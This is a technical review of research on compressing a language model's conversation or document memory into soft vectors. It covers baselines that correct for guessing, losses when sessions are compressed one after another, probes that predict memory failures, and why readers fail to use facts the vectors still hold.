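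The run without memory measures how well the model can answer from general knowledge and the question alone. Such a baseline can match an apparently strong result. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined methods that feed a model's internal vectors into another copy of the model, which then answers questions about them. A typical question asks for the currency of a country that appears in the original text. With Llama-3.1-8B, the better of two methods averaged 64% across six kinds of fact, and so did a copy that received only the original text and the question. With Ministral-8B, the copy given only text did better, at 68% against 61%.

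In that experiment, the baseline kept the text because the researchers wanted to know whether the vectors revealed anything the text did not. A compressed memory is supposed to replace the text, so its baseline must have neither the text nor the vectors.

Removing the memory has a drawback. A reader that always had a memory in training may behave oddly without one, perhaps by refusing to answer. Its score would then fall for reasons unrelated to the missing facts, and the memory would look more useful than it is. Another session's memory avoids this, since the reader receives the usual number of vectors in the usual form. If the other session comes from the same kind of user, the swap also controls for what a typical session would suggest. (The same mismatch can test whether the reader notices that the answer is missing, but that is a different ability.)

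For a single fact, the best replacement memory comes from a session that differs only in that fact, such as one where the door code is 5190 instead of 4827. If the reader receives the second session's memory and outputs "5910", this suggests that the memory preserved the code imperfectly. If it still outputs "4827", the code must have reached it by another route, such as a copy of the old conversation left in the prompt. And if the reader outputs "Biscuit" even with the memory of a session whose dog is called Pixel, its correct answer for the original session shouldn't count as recovered from the memory.

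### A score corrected for guessing

The results with and without memory can be combined into one number. Let $s$ be the share of questions that the reader answers from the memory, and suppose that it guesses the remainder with success rate $g$. Its overall accuracy is then $a = s + (1-s)g$, and solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

In an invented test, a reader answers 74% of the questions correctly with the right memory and 31% with no memory. The score is $(0.74 - 0.31)/(1 - 0.31) \approx 0.62$. If the same reader got 35% right with another session's memory, that would be the better baseline, and the score would fall to 0.60. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the 0.62 would be about ±0.13, so the small difference between the two baselines would mean little.

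The formula assumes that the facts missing from the memory are as easy to guess as the rest. The optimised vectors suggest that this may be wrong, since predictable words take up so little space in them. If a compressor learns to save its space for surprising facts, the ones it drops will be easier to guess than average. Suppose the reader in the invented test could guess half of the lost facts. Then $0.74 = s + 0.5(1-s)$, and the true share from memory is only 0.48. Keeping the results for each question, instead of only the two averages, would help to reveal this, because we could check whether the easily guessed facts were also the ones whose answers did not change with the memory.

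Real results can look quite different after the correction. On TriviaQA, where the model already answered most questions with no passage, *xRAG*'s single vector gets a corrected score of only 0.20. The full passage scores only 0.21, so the dataset is a poor test of either one.

When a model fails to answer many questions even with the full text, its full-text score is a fairer maximum than 100%. *When Less is More* reports the scores needed for this comparison on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. The F1 score was 9.1 with no text and 33.3 with the original text. With text reconstructed from the smallest writer's memory it was 24.1, so the memory preserved $(24.1 - 9.1)/(33.3 - 9.1) \approx 0.62$ of the benefit of having the text. For the largest writer, with an F1 score of 14.6, the share was only 0.23. Without subtracting the no-text baseline, the largest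 writer's share would have appeared to be almost half ($14.6/33.3 \approx 0.44$).

For the door code, $g$ is one in ten thousand, so the correction is too small to matter. A dog's name needs the correction, but its guessing rate is hard to know in advance because it depends on which names the model tends to guess and which names real users choose. The easiest fix is to draw the names at random from a long list when writing the test sessions. With 1,000 equally likely names, any reader without the memory will be right once in a thousand tries on average, whichever names it tends to guess. The same method works for language preferences, though with ten languages a blind guess would still succeed 10% of the time.

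A test using only door codes would have the clearest baseline for guessing but would be a poor test of memory in general. Compressors lose long arbitrary strings earlier than short ones, and a system might forget every code while keeping every name and preference. Randomly assigned names and preferences are closer to what users tell an assistant, and they still have a known guessing rate.

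## What gets lost when one session after another is compressed?

An assistant that someone uses for months has many sessions to remember, so its developers must decide what to do with the old vectors each time a session ends. They can keep them unchanged and add new ones, or compress them again together with the new text. Most experiments on this choice use successive segments of one long document instead of separate sessions.

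### Adding vectors or rewriting them

The AutoCompressor of Chevalier and colleagues adds a new set of summary vectors for each segment $S_i$ of a document. It appends special summary tokens to the segment, and the model's outputs at those positions are the segment's summary vectors, $\sigma_i$. Before the model reads $S_i$, it receives the summary vectors of all earlier segments, $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_{i-1}$.

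The recurrent memory transformer (RMT), an older design, passes on only $\sigma_{i-1}$, so a fact from $S_1$ can influence $S_5$ only if the model copied it into $\sigma_2$, $\sigma_3$ and $\sigma_4$ in turn. If each rewriting kept 95% of the facts (an invented figure), only 38% would remain after 19 rewritings. The memory also stays the same size while the history grows. After 28,672 tokens, an RMT with 50 vectors would have one for every 573 tokens, while an AutoCompressor would have 700 vectors, or one for about every 41 tokens.

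Chevalier and colleagues compared both designs on the last 2,048 tokens of long documents, using a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Without any earlier text, perplexity was 6.28. With one, two and three earlier segments, it fell to 5.98, 5.94 and 5.93 for the AutoCompressor, and to 6.02, 6.02 and 6.01 for RMT. Adding vectors, as the AutoCompressor does, worked better, but most of the benefit came from the nearest segment in both designs.

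This is partly because distant text is less useful for predicting the next word. But the vectors also lost some of the useful information in that text. With Llama-2-7B, extending the earlier text from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens lowered perplexity by 0.12 when the model could read the text itself, but by only 0.04 when it had summary vectors. The 150 vectors for all 6,144 tokens helped about as much as 512 tokens of plain text.

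The training method may also make old details more likely to be lost. To save memory, Chevalier and colleagues cut off the learning signal after two compression steps, so training doesn't directly favour storing a detail that matters only many segments later. They found that this did not harm perplexity, but losing one door code would barely change perplexity.

### Where compression matches the full text

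In *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several memories that add vectors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3 billion more tokens, with the text cut into segments of about 2,000 tokens. One version used soft tokens from the end of each segment, like an AutoCompressor, and another kept the cache entries of gist tokens placed there. The best version spread its gist tokens evenly through the text, so each came directly after the few tokens it had to store.

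The table compares that interleaved version with the uncompressed model and the soft-token version.

| Task | Full text | Interleaved gists, 4:1 | Interleaved gists, 16:1 | Soft tokens, 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with retrieved passages | 61.8 | 60.6 | 55.4 | 49.9 |
| Questions about long documents | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 35.2 |
| Learning from many examples | 62.3 | 70.6 | 49.3 | 29.4 |
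| Summarisation | 23.8 | 21.0 | 16.3 | 18.2 |
| Code | 66.1 | 63.0 | 59.2 | 59.3 |
| Ranking passages | 39.9 | 23.4 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Exact recall | 93.9 | 40.6 | 13.8 | 11.2 |

At four tokens per vector, interleaved gists nearly matched the full text on both kinds of question answering but lost more than half of the exact-recall score. The extra training didn't cause that loss, because an uncompressed model with the same training scored 91.0. Repeated compression didn't cause it either, since all these systems leave old vectors unchanged.

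The question-answering scores call for some caution because the comparison didn't include a run without passages. With soft tokens, the score on retrieved passages was 49.9 at both 4:1 and 16:1 compression, which may be close to what the model could score from general knowledge alone.

Deng and colleagues tested whether the gists still held the missing details by training a separate 8-billion-parameter model to write out the tokens behind each gist. It got 77.3% of tokens right at 4:1 compression, 39.9% at 8:1 and 19.3% at 16:1. The model was trained for only 2,000 steps, so longer training might have recovered more, but the result suggests that much of the exact wording never reached the gists in usable form.

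### Three failure patterns

Deng and colleagues found that the compressed model predicted words worst at the start of a segment, where it had almost no uncompressed text to rely on, a pattern they call "lost by the boundary". They then shortened prompts to different lengths so that the answer began in the middle of a segment or at a boundary. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 49.8% in the middle and 31.9% at a boundary. Scores on long-document questions fell from about 41 to between 22 and 27.

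An assistant starting a new session is in a similar position, because everything from earlier sessions is compressed and there is little new text. But the test probably overstates the problem here, because the user's question would still be in plain text. A prompt usually ends with its question, so at a boundary in the test, the model had probably just compressed the question too.

"Lost if surprise" means that compression is more likely to lose facts that don't fit the topic. Deng and colleagues inserted a sentence into a document that gave the "special food" or a special eight-digit number of either the document's subject or an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At 4:1 compression, whose food or number it was made almost no difference to recall. At 8:1, the model recalled 50.7% of the subject's foods and 35.8% of Mr. Tree's, and for numbers the scores were 69.2% and 59.0%.

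A door code that a user mentions once in a long conversation about a holiday is an off-topic fact. An ideal memory would keep it over on-topic details, which the reader could more easily guess. The test doesn't show whether the vectors lacked the off-topic facts or the reader failed to find them, but the user would get a wrong answer either way.

In the "lost along the way" pattern, the model starts an exact string correctly and then makes a mistake. Asked for a 32-digit identifier, the compressed model got the first 8 digits right in 77.3% of cases, the first 16 in 52.5% and all 32 in 38.2%. Uncompressed models did equally well at every length. Deng and colleagues think compression scatters a long string over several gists, and the model loses track as it moves between them.

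A steady error rate would explain most of the decline too. If every block of eight digits were correct as often as the first, $0.773^4 \approx 36\%$ of the identifiers would be entirely correct, close to the observed 38.2%. At the same error rate per digit, about 88% of four-digit door codes would be entirely correct.

### Two remedies

One remedy is a reconstruction loss for each gist: a small one-layer decoder has to write out the few tokens that the gist replaces. The other remedy gives more weight in training to tokens that depend on older text. For each token $x_i$, the original model's probability given the full text is divided by its probability given only the current segment, and the weight grows with this ratio up to a limit $c$:

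$$w_i \propto \min\left(\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{full text})}{P(x_i \mid \text{current segment})},\; c\right)$$

(The published formula has the ratio upside down, which would give these tokens less weight, but the accompanying explanation makes the intention clear.)

At 4:1, the reconstruction loss raised the exact-recall score from 40.6 to 62.0, and reweighting raised it to 54.3. Using both raised it to 62.1, still far below the uncompressed model's 93.9. At 16:1, using both raised it only from 13.8 to 14.9. Neither remedy changed the score on long-document questions by as much as one point at 4:1. This difference between exact recall and long-document questions would explain why Liu and colleagues dropped the reconstruction loss and Li and colleagues kept it. The remedies reduced the boundary problem only a little, raising GSM8K accuracy at a boundary from 31.9% to at most 34.3%.

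### Why models neglect old vectors

Chevalier and colleagues (2023) suspected that models learn summary vectors slowly because most words can be predicted from the plain text around them. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UniGist*, found evidence for this in a model with interleaved gists. In textbooks, most tokens gave little attention weight to anything outside their own segment. In a retrieval task with many similar items, the relevant earlier passage also received little attention.

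The loss at different positions supported the same conclusion. Near the end of a segment, it was about as low as for an uncompressed model, so better gists could hardly have reduced it further. Only the tokens near the beginning of a segment provided much training signal for improving the gists. The attention weights alone don't prove that neglect came first, since a model might also ignore old gists because they contain little useful information.

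UniGist changes the training so that the model can't rely as much on nearby text. It drops the segments and lets each token attend to roughly the last 128 ordinary tokens, all earlier gists and a few fixed tokens at the start. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 4:1, UniGist scored 91.3 on exact recall, compared with 99.3 without compression. Activation Beacon, which also interleaves gists but trains segment by segment, scored 61.8, and an AutoCompressor scored 23.2. UniGist also predicted text almost equally well at every position.

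Deng and colleagues then varied the amount of nearby plain text in a smaller model. Scores on exact recall and on questions with retrieved passages were highest at 128 tokens and fell when the model could see more. This is better evidence than the attention weights because it directly tests the effect of giving a model more plain text. It also means developers could improve answers about old sessions by limiting nearby plain text, without storing more vectors, though the tests used long inputs rather than a series of separate conversations.

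### Compressing conversation histories

*LatentPress* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compresses records of conversations between users and assistants. Its writer uses copies of the reader's two lowest layers and a small trainable network. It averages neighbouring positions into soft tokens for an unmodified reader. Only the assistant's turns are compressed, by a factor of 8, 16 or 32. The user's turns stay as ordinary word vectors, so the overall compression ratio is between 4.6 and 7.7.

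Xu and colleagues trained the writer on 2,000 general conversations and tested it on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about past chat sessions. The table shows the share of correct answers with Qwen2.5-7B as the reader. The last column covers questions about a specific fact the user mentioned in one session.

| Form of the history | Ratio | All questions | Facts about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
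| Full text | 1 | 0.490 | 0.946 |
| LatentPress | 4.62 | 0.476 | 0.938 |
| LatentPress | 7.70 | 0.504 | 0.938 |
| In-context autoencoder | 4.12 | 0.452 | 0.548 |
| In-context autoencoder | 8.96 | 0.318 | 0.381 |
| Text summary | 12.06 | 0.184 | 0.297 |

LatentPress matched the full text here but scored below it with a stronger reader, Qwen3-8B. Its high scores on facts about the user don't show that soft tokens preserve such facts, because LatentPress keeps the user's messages as text. If a user mentions her door code, the reader later finds it in her own words. The autoencoder, which compressed both sides of the conversation, lost about four in ten of the facts that the reader could find in the full text.

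When Xu and colleagues compressed only the user's turns instead of the assistant's, overall accuracy fell to 0.087, although the history was only about 9% shorter. They conclude that the answers lie mostly in what users say. This is plausible, but the autoencoder compressed the user's turns with much less damage, scoring 0.452. Accuracy also fell to 0.217 when Xu and colleagues removed the assistant's turns and kept every word from the user, so missing user facts can't account for all the low scores.

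Questions about what the assistant said are a better test of the soft tokens. In one printed example, the user asks for the name of a romantic Italian restaurant in Rome that the assistant had recommended, and the reader correctly answers "Roscioli". But the reader may have guessed the name, since the restaurant is well known, or copied it from an uncompressed turn in which the user repeated it.

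### Keeping exact values as text

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling software tools, build up records full of file paths, identifiers and numbers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, compress these records without training a writer. Their method relies on models in which some layers keep a running state, a matrix $S$ that changes with every token. For a token with key $k_i$ and value $v_i$, they measure how much of the value the state did not already predict:

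$$\chi_i = \frac{\text{RMS}(v_i - \alpha_i S_{i-1} k_i)}{\text{RMS}(v_i)}$$

RMS is the root mean square, and $\alpha_i$ is the share of the old state that the layer keeps. (The published version adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) If $\chi_i$ is small, the token added little that was new. A second check makes sure the model can still recover the value from the state at the end of the tool's output. The method averages tokens that pass both checks into soft tokens for the later layers. When a filter recognises exact values, it keeps them as ordinary tokens, but it can miss some.

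On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, a 9-billion-parameter agent completed 33.33% of tasks with this compression and 32.14% without any. When He and colleagues switched off the filter for exact values, the agent completed only 20.83%. When they kept the filter but deleted the selected tokens instead of replacing them with soft tokens, it still completed 32.74%. The percentages fit a test of 168 tasks, in which case the soft tokens made a difference of one task. The agent's success therefore depended far more on the values kept as text. (Deletion did not remove the other tokens completely, because the early layers had already read them and kept their own record.)

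The same approach would preserve a door code in a stored session, and the user could read and correct the code. But such a filter might not classify a dog's name or a preference for Spanish replies as an exact value. He et al. also tested records that grow during a single task, so their results don't show how well an agent could report on earlier, separate sessions.

### Mixing up sessions

None of these studies measured how often a reader attributes a fact to the wrong session. Chevalier and colleagues came close to the right set-up when they joined the summary vectors of up to ten separately compressed passages. Perplexity fell by 1.0% with one passage and by 3.7% with ten, although the model had trained with at most three sets of vectors. A model can therefore benefit from several independent memories at once, but its predictions can improve even if it can't tell which passage a fact came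 from.

Xu and colleagues gave the reader only the sessions needed for each question, so irrelevant sessions couldn't confuse it. But some questions required facts from several sessions, such as the difference between a taxi fare and a train fare, and others asked about facts that had changed. A mix-up on these questions would count as a wrong answer, but the scores don't separate mix-ups from other errors.

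A direct test could use two sessions with different values for the same fact. Suppose a user gives her door code as 4827 in January and, after moving, as 5190 in June. If the reader answers "5190" when asked for the January code, it has probably confused the sessions. Researchers would need to run the same test with both sessions in plain text, because a model may confuse them even without compression.

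## What can a probe detect in the compressed vectors?

When a reader gets an old door code wrong, the answer doesn't show whether the memory lost the code or the reader failed to find it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to test whether those vectors carry a particular piece of information. It doesn't rely on the reader's answers.

### What a probe shows

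Suppose we compress 2,000 sessions, half of which mention a pet, and label each session's memory vector $m$ accordingly. The simplest probe is linear. It learns a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and estimates the probability that the session mentioned a pet:

$$P(\text{pet} \mid m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot m + b)}}$$

If the probe does well on new sessions, the vectors must differ in some regular way between sessions that mention pets and sessions that don't. But the reader may not use that difference, or it may adopt a friendlier tone because of it and still reply "I don't know" when the user asks what pets she has. The difference may also reflect message length instead of pets, if people who mention pets tend to write longer messages.

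A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is missing, because the vectors may hold it in a form too complicated for a small classifier to detect. And a probe tests only for what its labels describe, so it can't list a memory's unknown contents.

### Predicting when a memory will fail

Belikova, Rozhevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained probes to predict whether a compressed memory would lead to a wrong answer. They used xRAG, in which a small network, the projector, converts a search system's vector for each passage into a single soft token. Training changes less than 0.1% of the parameters and leaves the 7-billion-parameter reader frozen. The search system's vector is designed for finding the passage, so it may not preserve every detail needed to answer a question.

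Belikova and colleagues use the term overflow for cases in which the reader answers correctly from the full text but wrongly from the compressed vectors:

$$\mathcal{O}_i = \mathbf{1}\big(\mathcal{T}_i^{\text{ref}} = 1 \;\wedge\; \mathcal{T}_i(\mathbf{C}_i) = 0\big)$$

For question $i$, $\mathcal{T}_i^{\text{ref}}$ is 1 if the answer from the full text is correct, and $\mathcal{T}_i(\mathbf{C}_i)$ is 1 if the answer from the compressed vectors $\mathbf{C}_i$ is correct. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ sets $\mathcal{O}_i$ to 1 when both conditions in the brackets hold and to 0 otherwise.

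The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuADv2 (which asks about Wikipedia passages) and HotpotQA (which requires facts from several paragraphs). The researchers kept only questions that the reader answered correctly with the full text, so every wrong answer it gave from the vector counted as overflow. xRAG's compression module had trained on data from all three collections, so compressing these texts was probably easier than compressing a new user's sessions would be.

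### Looking for signs of a full vector

An overfull vector may look different from other vectors, whatever the question. Belikova and colleagues tested this with three "saturation statistics". Hoyer's sparsity is 0 if all the numbers in a vector have the same size and 1 if only one number differs from zero. Excess kurtosis is high when a few numbers are far larger than a bell curve would produce. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the vector's energy is spread across slow and fast waves when the vector is treated as a signal. The researchers expected an informative vector to have a few strong components and an overfull one to look more like noise.

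The statistics distinguished xRAG's vectors from ordinary token vectors almost perfectly but were nearly useless for predicting overflow. A vector can look unlike an ordinary token's vector for reasons unrelated to how much it holds. Three properties of the original passage didn't help much either: its length, how predictable it was to the model, and how far a program such as gzip could shrink it. Belikova and colleagues suggest that these properties may matter more for longer passages than the fairly short ones they used.

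### Adding the question

The researchers compared predictors using ROC-AUC. This is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of overflow than to a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.

| What the predictor receives | TriviaQA | SQuADv2 | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the original passage | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.541 |
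| Saturation statistics | 0.568 | 0.529 | 0.533 |
| Memory vector | 0.687 | 0.662 | 0.653 |
| Memory vector and question vector | 0.725 | 0.703 | 0.720 |

In the last two rows, the probes received each vector both before and after the projector converted it.

A probe given only the memory assigns the same score to every question about a passage. If a session's vector preserves the dog's name but loses the door code, a question about the dog will succeed and one about the code will overflow, so the same score can't be right for both. Giving the probe the question as well raised ROC-AUC by 0.04 to 0.07.

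Belikova and colleagues conclude that overflow comes from a mismatch between what the vector contains and what the question needs, and that a detector must model how the two interact. The first claim is reasonable, but the results don't support the second. A linear probe that receives a memory vector $m$ and a question vector $q$ side by side computes

$$s = w_m \cdot m + w_q \cdot q + b.$$

The linear probe adds a risk score for the memory to a separate risk score for the question. If it rates questions about door codes as riskier than questions about dogs, it will do so for every memory, including one that kept the code and lost the dog's name. More complex probes could have learned how a question's risk depends on the memory, but their scores typically differed from the linear probe's by less than one percentage point.

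The improvement may therefore occur because some questions are harder to answer from any compressed vector. A probe that received only the question would help test this, but the published results tables don't include one.

The probes did no better when they used the reader's internal vectors after it had processed the memory and the question, with ROC-AUCs of 0.719 on TriviaQA, 0.713 on SQuADv2 and 0.733 on HotpotQA. Belikova and colleagues take this as evidence that compression, rather than answer generation, determines the failure. But predicting a failure early doesn't show what causes it. If the reader regularly failed to use dates that the vector contained, a probe could learn to predict, before the reader ran, that it would fail on any question about a date.

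A ROC-AUC of 0.72 is also too low for a reliable warning. If the scores for overflow and non-overflow cases followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the overflow cases would also flag about half of the correct answers. That might be good enough to decide when to reopen the original text, if the system still has it, but a user could not rely on it to tell whether her door code is missing. Belikova and colleagues call for higher accuracy before such classifiers are used in safety-critical applications.

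### Lost, unused and guessed facts

Overflow is defined by a wrong answer, so the label covers two different failures. The vector may have lost the fact, or it may hold the fact in a form that the reader doesn't use. If the fact is lost, the system needs a larger memory or the original text, whereas retraining the reader can sometimes fix the second failure. A probe trained on overflow labels can't distinguish the two failures because both have the same label.

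Guesses cause the opposite problem, because a case counts as free of overflow if the reader answers correctly from general knowledge, even when the vector contains nothing useful. This could especially affect TriviaQA, since a model can answer many of its questions without any passage. Part of a probe's score could come from recognising passages about famous subjects, on which the reader needs little help. Removing questions that the reader can answer without the vector would make the labels more accurate.

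### Losses between the writer's layers

Belikova and colleagues examined a finished memory, while *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for losses inside the writer. An in-context autoencoder passes on only its last layer's output, so a detail that a memory token picks up halfway through the writer is lost unless every later layer preserves it.

To measure how much survives, the researchers describe taking the memory tokens' vectors from a layer $\ell$ and placing them before a request to reproduce the passage. A frozen reader then predicts the original text, and the score is the average loss per token:

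$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_\ell = \frac{\sum_i \text{loss}_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Here $\text{loss}_i$ is the total loss on text $i$ and $n_i$ is its number of tokens. The formula allows a separate value for each layer, but the paper reports only one loss per compression system. Systems with a higher loss tended to answer questions worse.

The paper's layer-by-layer curve comes from a different experiment, which measures question answering instead of reconstruction loss. For each layer they tested, Ye and colleagues averaged the vectors in groups of four, trained a small network to turn the averages into soft tokens, and scored the answers on SQuAD and HotpotQA. F1 went up and down across the layers and was lowest at the final one. Middle layers worked best when the answer was a phrase in the passage, while early and late layers were more useful for questions that required reasoning.

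Ye and colleagues call the problem "layerwise dilution". They say a model's later layers prepare its output, and details from earlier layers mix with more abstract information until the reader can no longer recover them easily. Their compressor, ComprExIT, avoids this by combining vectors from all layers of a frozen model. They also trained versions that used only one layer. The table gives the average F1 on six question sets for a 16-layer model.

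| Source of the vectors | F1 |
|---|---|
| Word vectors, before the first layer | 44.5 |
| Layer 5 | 61.4 |
| Layer 9 | 63.9 |
| Layer 14 | 60.7 |
| Last layer | 49.4 |
| All layers combined | 66.6 |

These scores measure how easily the reader can use the vectors, which may differ from how much information the vectors hold. The word vectors identify every token of the text, and each layer computes its output from the layer before, so no later layer can contain more information about the text. Yet F1 rises by almost 20 points between the word vectors and layer 9, so the layer 9 vectors must lose less information when averaged or be easier for the reader to use. The drop at the last layer may also be partly due to the form of the vectors. Since ComprExIT uses the vectors of the text's own tokens, its scores don't directly show that a memory token gains a detail and then loses it.

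Ye and colleagues found another possible cause of information loss, which is that each memory token attends to the text independently of the others. In the autoencoder, many of them attended to the same places. In one passage, most did not attend to the name "Marcus", while "Broncos" received too much attention. ComprExIT instead uses a shared plan to assign parts of the text to its vectors, and replacing that plan with ordinary local attention lowered its F1 from 66.6 to 61.9. However, attention is only indirect evidence of what a vector holds, because a memory token can also get information about "Marcus" from a neighbouring token that has already attended to the name.

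### Testing the vectors with a new decoder

A frozen reader may fail to reproduce a text because the vectors don't suit that reader. So Ye and colleagues froze three trained writers and trained a small decoder from scratch for each one to reproduce 512-token texts from its vectors. The loss per token was 4.29 for the in-context autoencoder, 4.18 for 500xCompressor and 0.64 for ComprExIT. The difference between the autoencoder and ComprExIT is about 5.3 bits per token, so the new decoder could recover far more of the text from ComprExIT's vectors.

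Ye and colleagues also put these losses on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 corresponds to treating all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely and 1 means full recovery. The autoencoder scores 0.635. A trained language model can easily score above 0 without any memory, and the scale doesn't correct for this guessing, so the score doesn't mean that the decoder recovered 63.5% of the text from the vectors.

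The autoencoder's high loss doesn't show that its vectors were almost empty, either. For this comparison, Ye and colleagues trained it to continue texts and answer questions, without the reconstruction training that Ge and colleagues used. With its own reader, it scored 65.9 F1 on questions, versus 73.4 for a tuned model that had the full text. Its vectors may have held the facts without the exact wording, or in a form that the small decoder couldn't learn to read. The result for 500xCompressor is harder to interpret because it normally gives its reader cache entries, whereas the test used the writer's last-layer vectors.

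### Keys and values in a Cartridge

A Cartridge has no writer with layers to examine, but its cache entries consist of keys, which steer attention, and values, which carry the information. In *Learned Structure in Cartridges*, Diaz (2025) compared how the two change during training. In a Cartridge for Llama 3.2 3B, the values often changed direction about ten times as much as the keys between consecutive saved versions. The values also came to use their available dimensions more fully. Diaz proposes that the keys act as stable routers, while the values store most of the compressed document.

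To test this, Diaz trained two Cartridges on different material and combined the keys of one with the values of the other. The values came from a Cartridge trained on clinical records, and the model answered 200 five-option questions about those records.

| Model | Correct with original keys | Correct with swapped keys | Correct both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 68 | 34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 57 | 28 |
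| Qwen3 4B | 71 | 57 | 40 |

Diaz describes the loss as mild, and the totals for the Llama models support that. But random guessing would get about 40 questions right, and Qwen3's margin above that score fell by nearly half, from 31 questions to 17. Diaz suggests that Qwen3's keys differ more from layer to layer and so transfer less well.

Individual answers changed more than the totals did. Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 76 questions correctly, and with swapped keys it got only 34 of those right. Two unrelated sets of correct answers with these totals would overlap on about 26. Some of this instability is expected at such low scores, because many of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Even so, the keys may affect which facts the model finds.

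The two Cartridges also started from the same text, a Wikipedia article about gradients. Keys barely move during training, so the shared starting text alone would keep them similar, and the experiment doesn't show that Cartridges with different starting texts could exchange keys. Eyuboglu and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can at least use independently trained keys side by side. They joined a Cartridge for a Pepsi annual report to one for an AMD annual report, and the model answered questions that involved both documents without further training.

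If Diaz is right about the different roles of keys and values, someone looking for a door code in a Cartridge should train a probe on the values, since the keys may mostly reflect the text that training started from. The probe would still need labelled examples from many Cartridges, each trained separately on a different session.

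## Why can a model recite its memory and still answer questions about it wrongly?

A probe trained on wrong answers can't distinguish between a fact the memory lost and one the reader failed to use. In *Bridging the Memorization-Utilization Gap*, Ting, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated the two by keeping the compressed vectors fixed and retraining only the reader, which then gave many more correct answers. They think the reader improved because it learned to write out the relevant passage before answering.

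### One vector for 16 tokens

Ting and colleagues start with one language model, Qwen2.5 with 7 or 32 billion parameters, as both writer and reader. The writer cuts the text into chunks of 16 tokens and runs the model on each chunk. If $h_{i,j}$ is the last layer's vector for token $j$ of chunk $i$, the chunk's soft token is

$$m_i = W\left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} h_{i,j}\right),$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix. The reader receives the soft tokens in order, followed by the question. (Each soft token sits between two marker tokens, so the text takes up about a fifth of its original length in the reader's input, not a sixteenth.)

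Training has three stages. Pretraining begins with reconstructing and continuing texts, and later adds summaries and questions. Supervised tuning then trains the writer and reader on 144,000 examples of question answering, with $W$ fixed. The last stage is reinforcement learning on 60,000 questions. The reader produces 8 or 16 answers to each question, another language model judges them against a reference answer, and training makes the correct ones more probable. The reader may use up to 600 tokens, and the training does not prescribe how it should reach the answer. In this stage, Ting and colleagues trained only the reader, using soft tokens computed once by the writer from the second stage.

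### Good recitation, weaker answers

After pretraining, both models could recite texts of up to about 2,000 tokens almost perfectly. Their ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words the output and the original share, was at least 0.98, and their ROUGE-L score, which also takes word order into account, was at least 0.96. At 4,096 tokens, ROUGE-1 fell to 0.84. The in-context autoencoder could recite only about 500 tokens, with four times as many vectors per token.

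The next table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, as judged by Qwen2.5-72B. The familiar questions come from three collections used in training (HotpotQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions), and the new ones from five others.

| Reader | 7B, familiar | 7B, new | 32B, familiar | 32B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors, after supervised tuning | 75.6 | 58.5 | 81.5 | 65.6 |
| Vectors, after reinforcement learning | 82.1 | 67.0 | 86.2 | 75.8 |
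| Full text, standard Qwen2.5 | 83.1 | 71.9 | 87.9 | 76.9 |

Reinforcement learning closed most of the gap to the full text on average, but results differed widely between datasets. On SQuAD's questions about details, the final 7B reader scored 79.8% from the vectors, while the standard model scored 92.3% with the text. On HotpotQA's multi-paragraph questions, the reader scored 80.5%, higher than the standard model's 76.7%.

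A model can also answer questions about a text that it probably couldn't recite, because it has to recover only the part relevant to the question. On HotpotQA-style questions with texts of 4,000 to 120,000 tokens, the final 32B reader scored 57.4% from the vectors, while the standard model scored 53.2% from the text.

### "Biberon", king of "Tiber"

One of the printed examples is about Ocnus, a figure from Roman mythology. It asks where the city ruled by his father was in relation to Rome. One passage in the compressed text says that Ocnus was the son of Manto and Tiberinus, king of Alba Longa, and another says that Alba Longa was 12 miles southeast of Rome.

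After supervised tuning, the 32B reader wrote that, according to the text, Ocnus and Manto were the children of "Biberon", a king of "Tiber". It added that the river Tiber flows through Rome, so the city must have been near the river. After reinforcement learning, the reader first wrote out the sentence about Ocnus's parents, then the sentence about Alba Longa, and gave the correct answer.

To produce the wrong answer, the reader seems to have recovered pieces of the passage, combined them incorrectly, and presented the result as what the text states. "Biberon" and "Tiber" both resemble parts of "Tiberinus", and Manto does appear in the passage, but as Ocnus's mother, not his sister.

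A second example shows the same kind of error with numbers. The question is which football club has won the most Old Firm games, the matches between Rangers and Celtic. According to the source, Rangers have won 159 and Celtic 152, with 98 draws. The supervised reader gave Rangers 152 wins and Celtic 59, with 192 draws. It assigned Celtic's number of wins to Rangers, and its figures add up to 403, although the same answer put the total at 409. The final reader gave the correct numbers.

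### What the fixed vectors prove

The reader computes its answer $A$ from the vectors $M$ and the question $q$, without access to the text $T$. Whatever its weights are, therefore,

$$I(T; A \mid q) \le I(T; M \mid q),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Retraining the reader can raise the left side but not the right. So if the final reader gets a fact right without guessing it, the vectors already held that fact when the supervised reader got it wrong. The reverse doesn't follow, because a fact that both readers miss may still be in the vectors.

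The argument holds only if the new correct answers are not guesses. Ting and colleagues report no run without the memory, and reinforcement learning may have made the reader better at using its general knowledge. But the 7B reader gained 13.2 points on SQuAD, where the answers are often hard to guess, and SQuAD was not among its training collections. Better guessing is unlikely to explain all of that gain.

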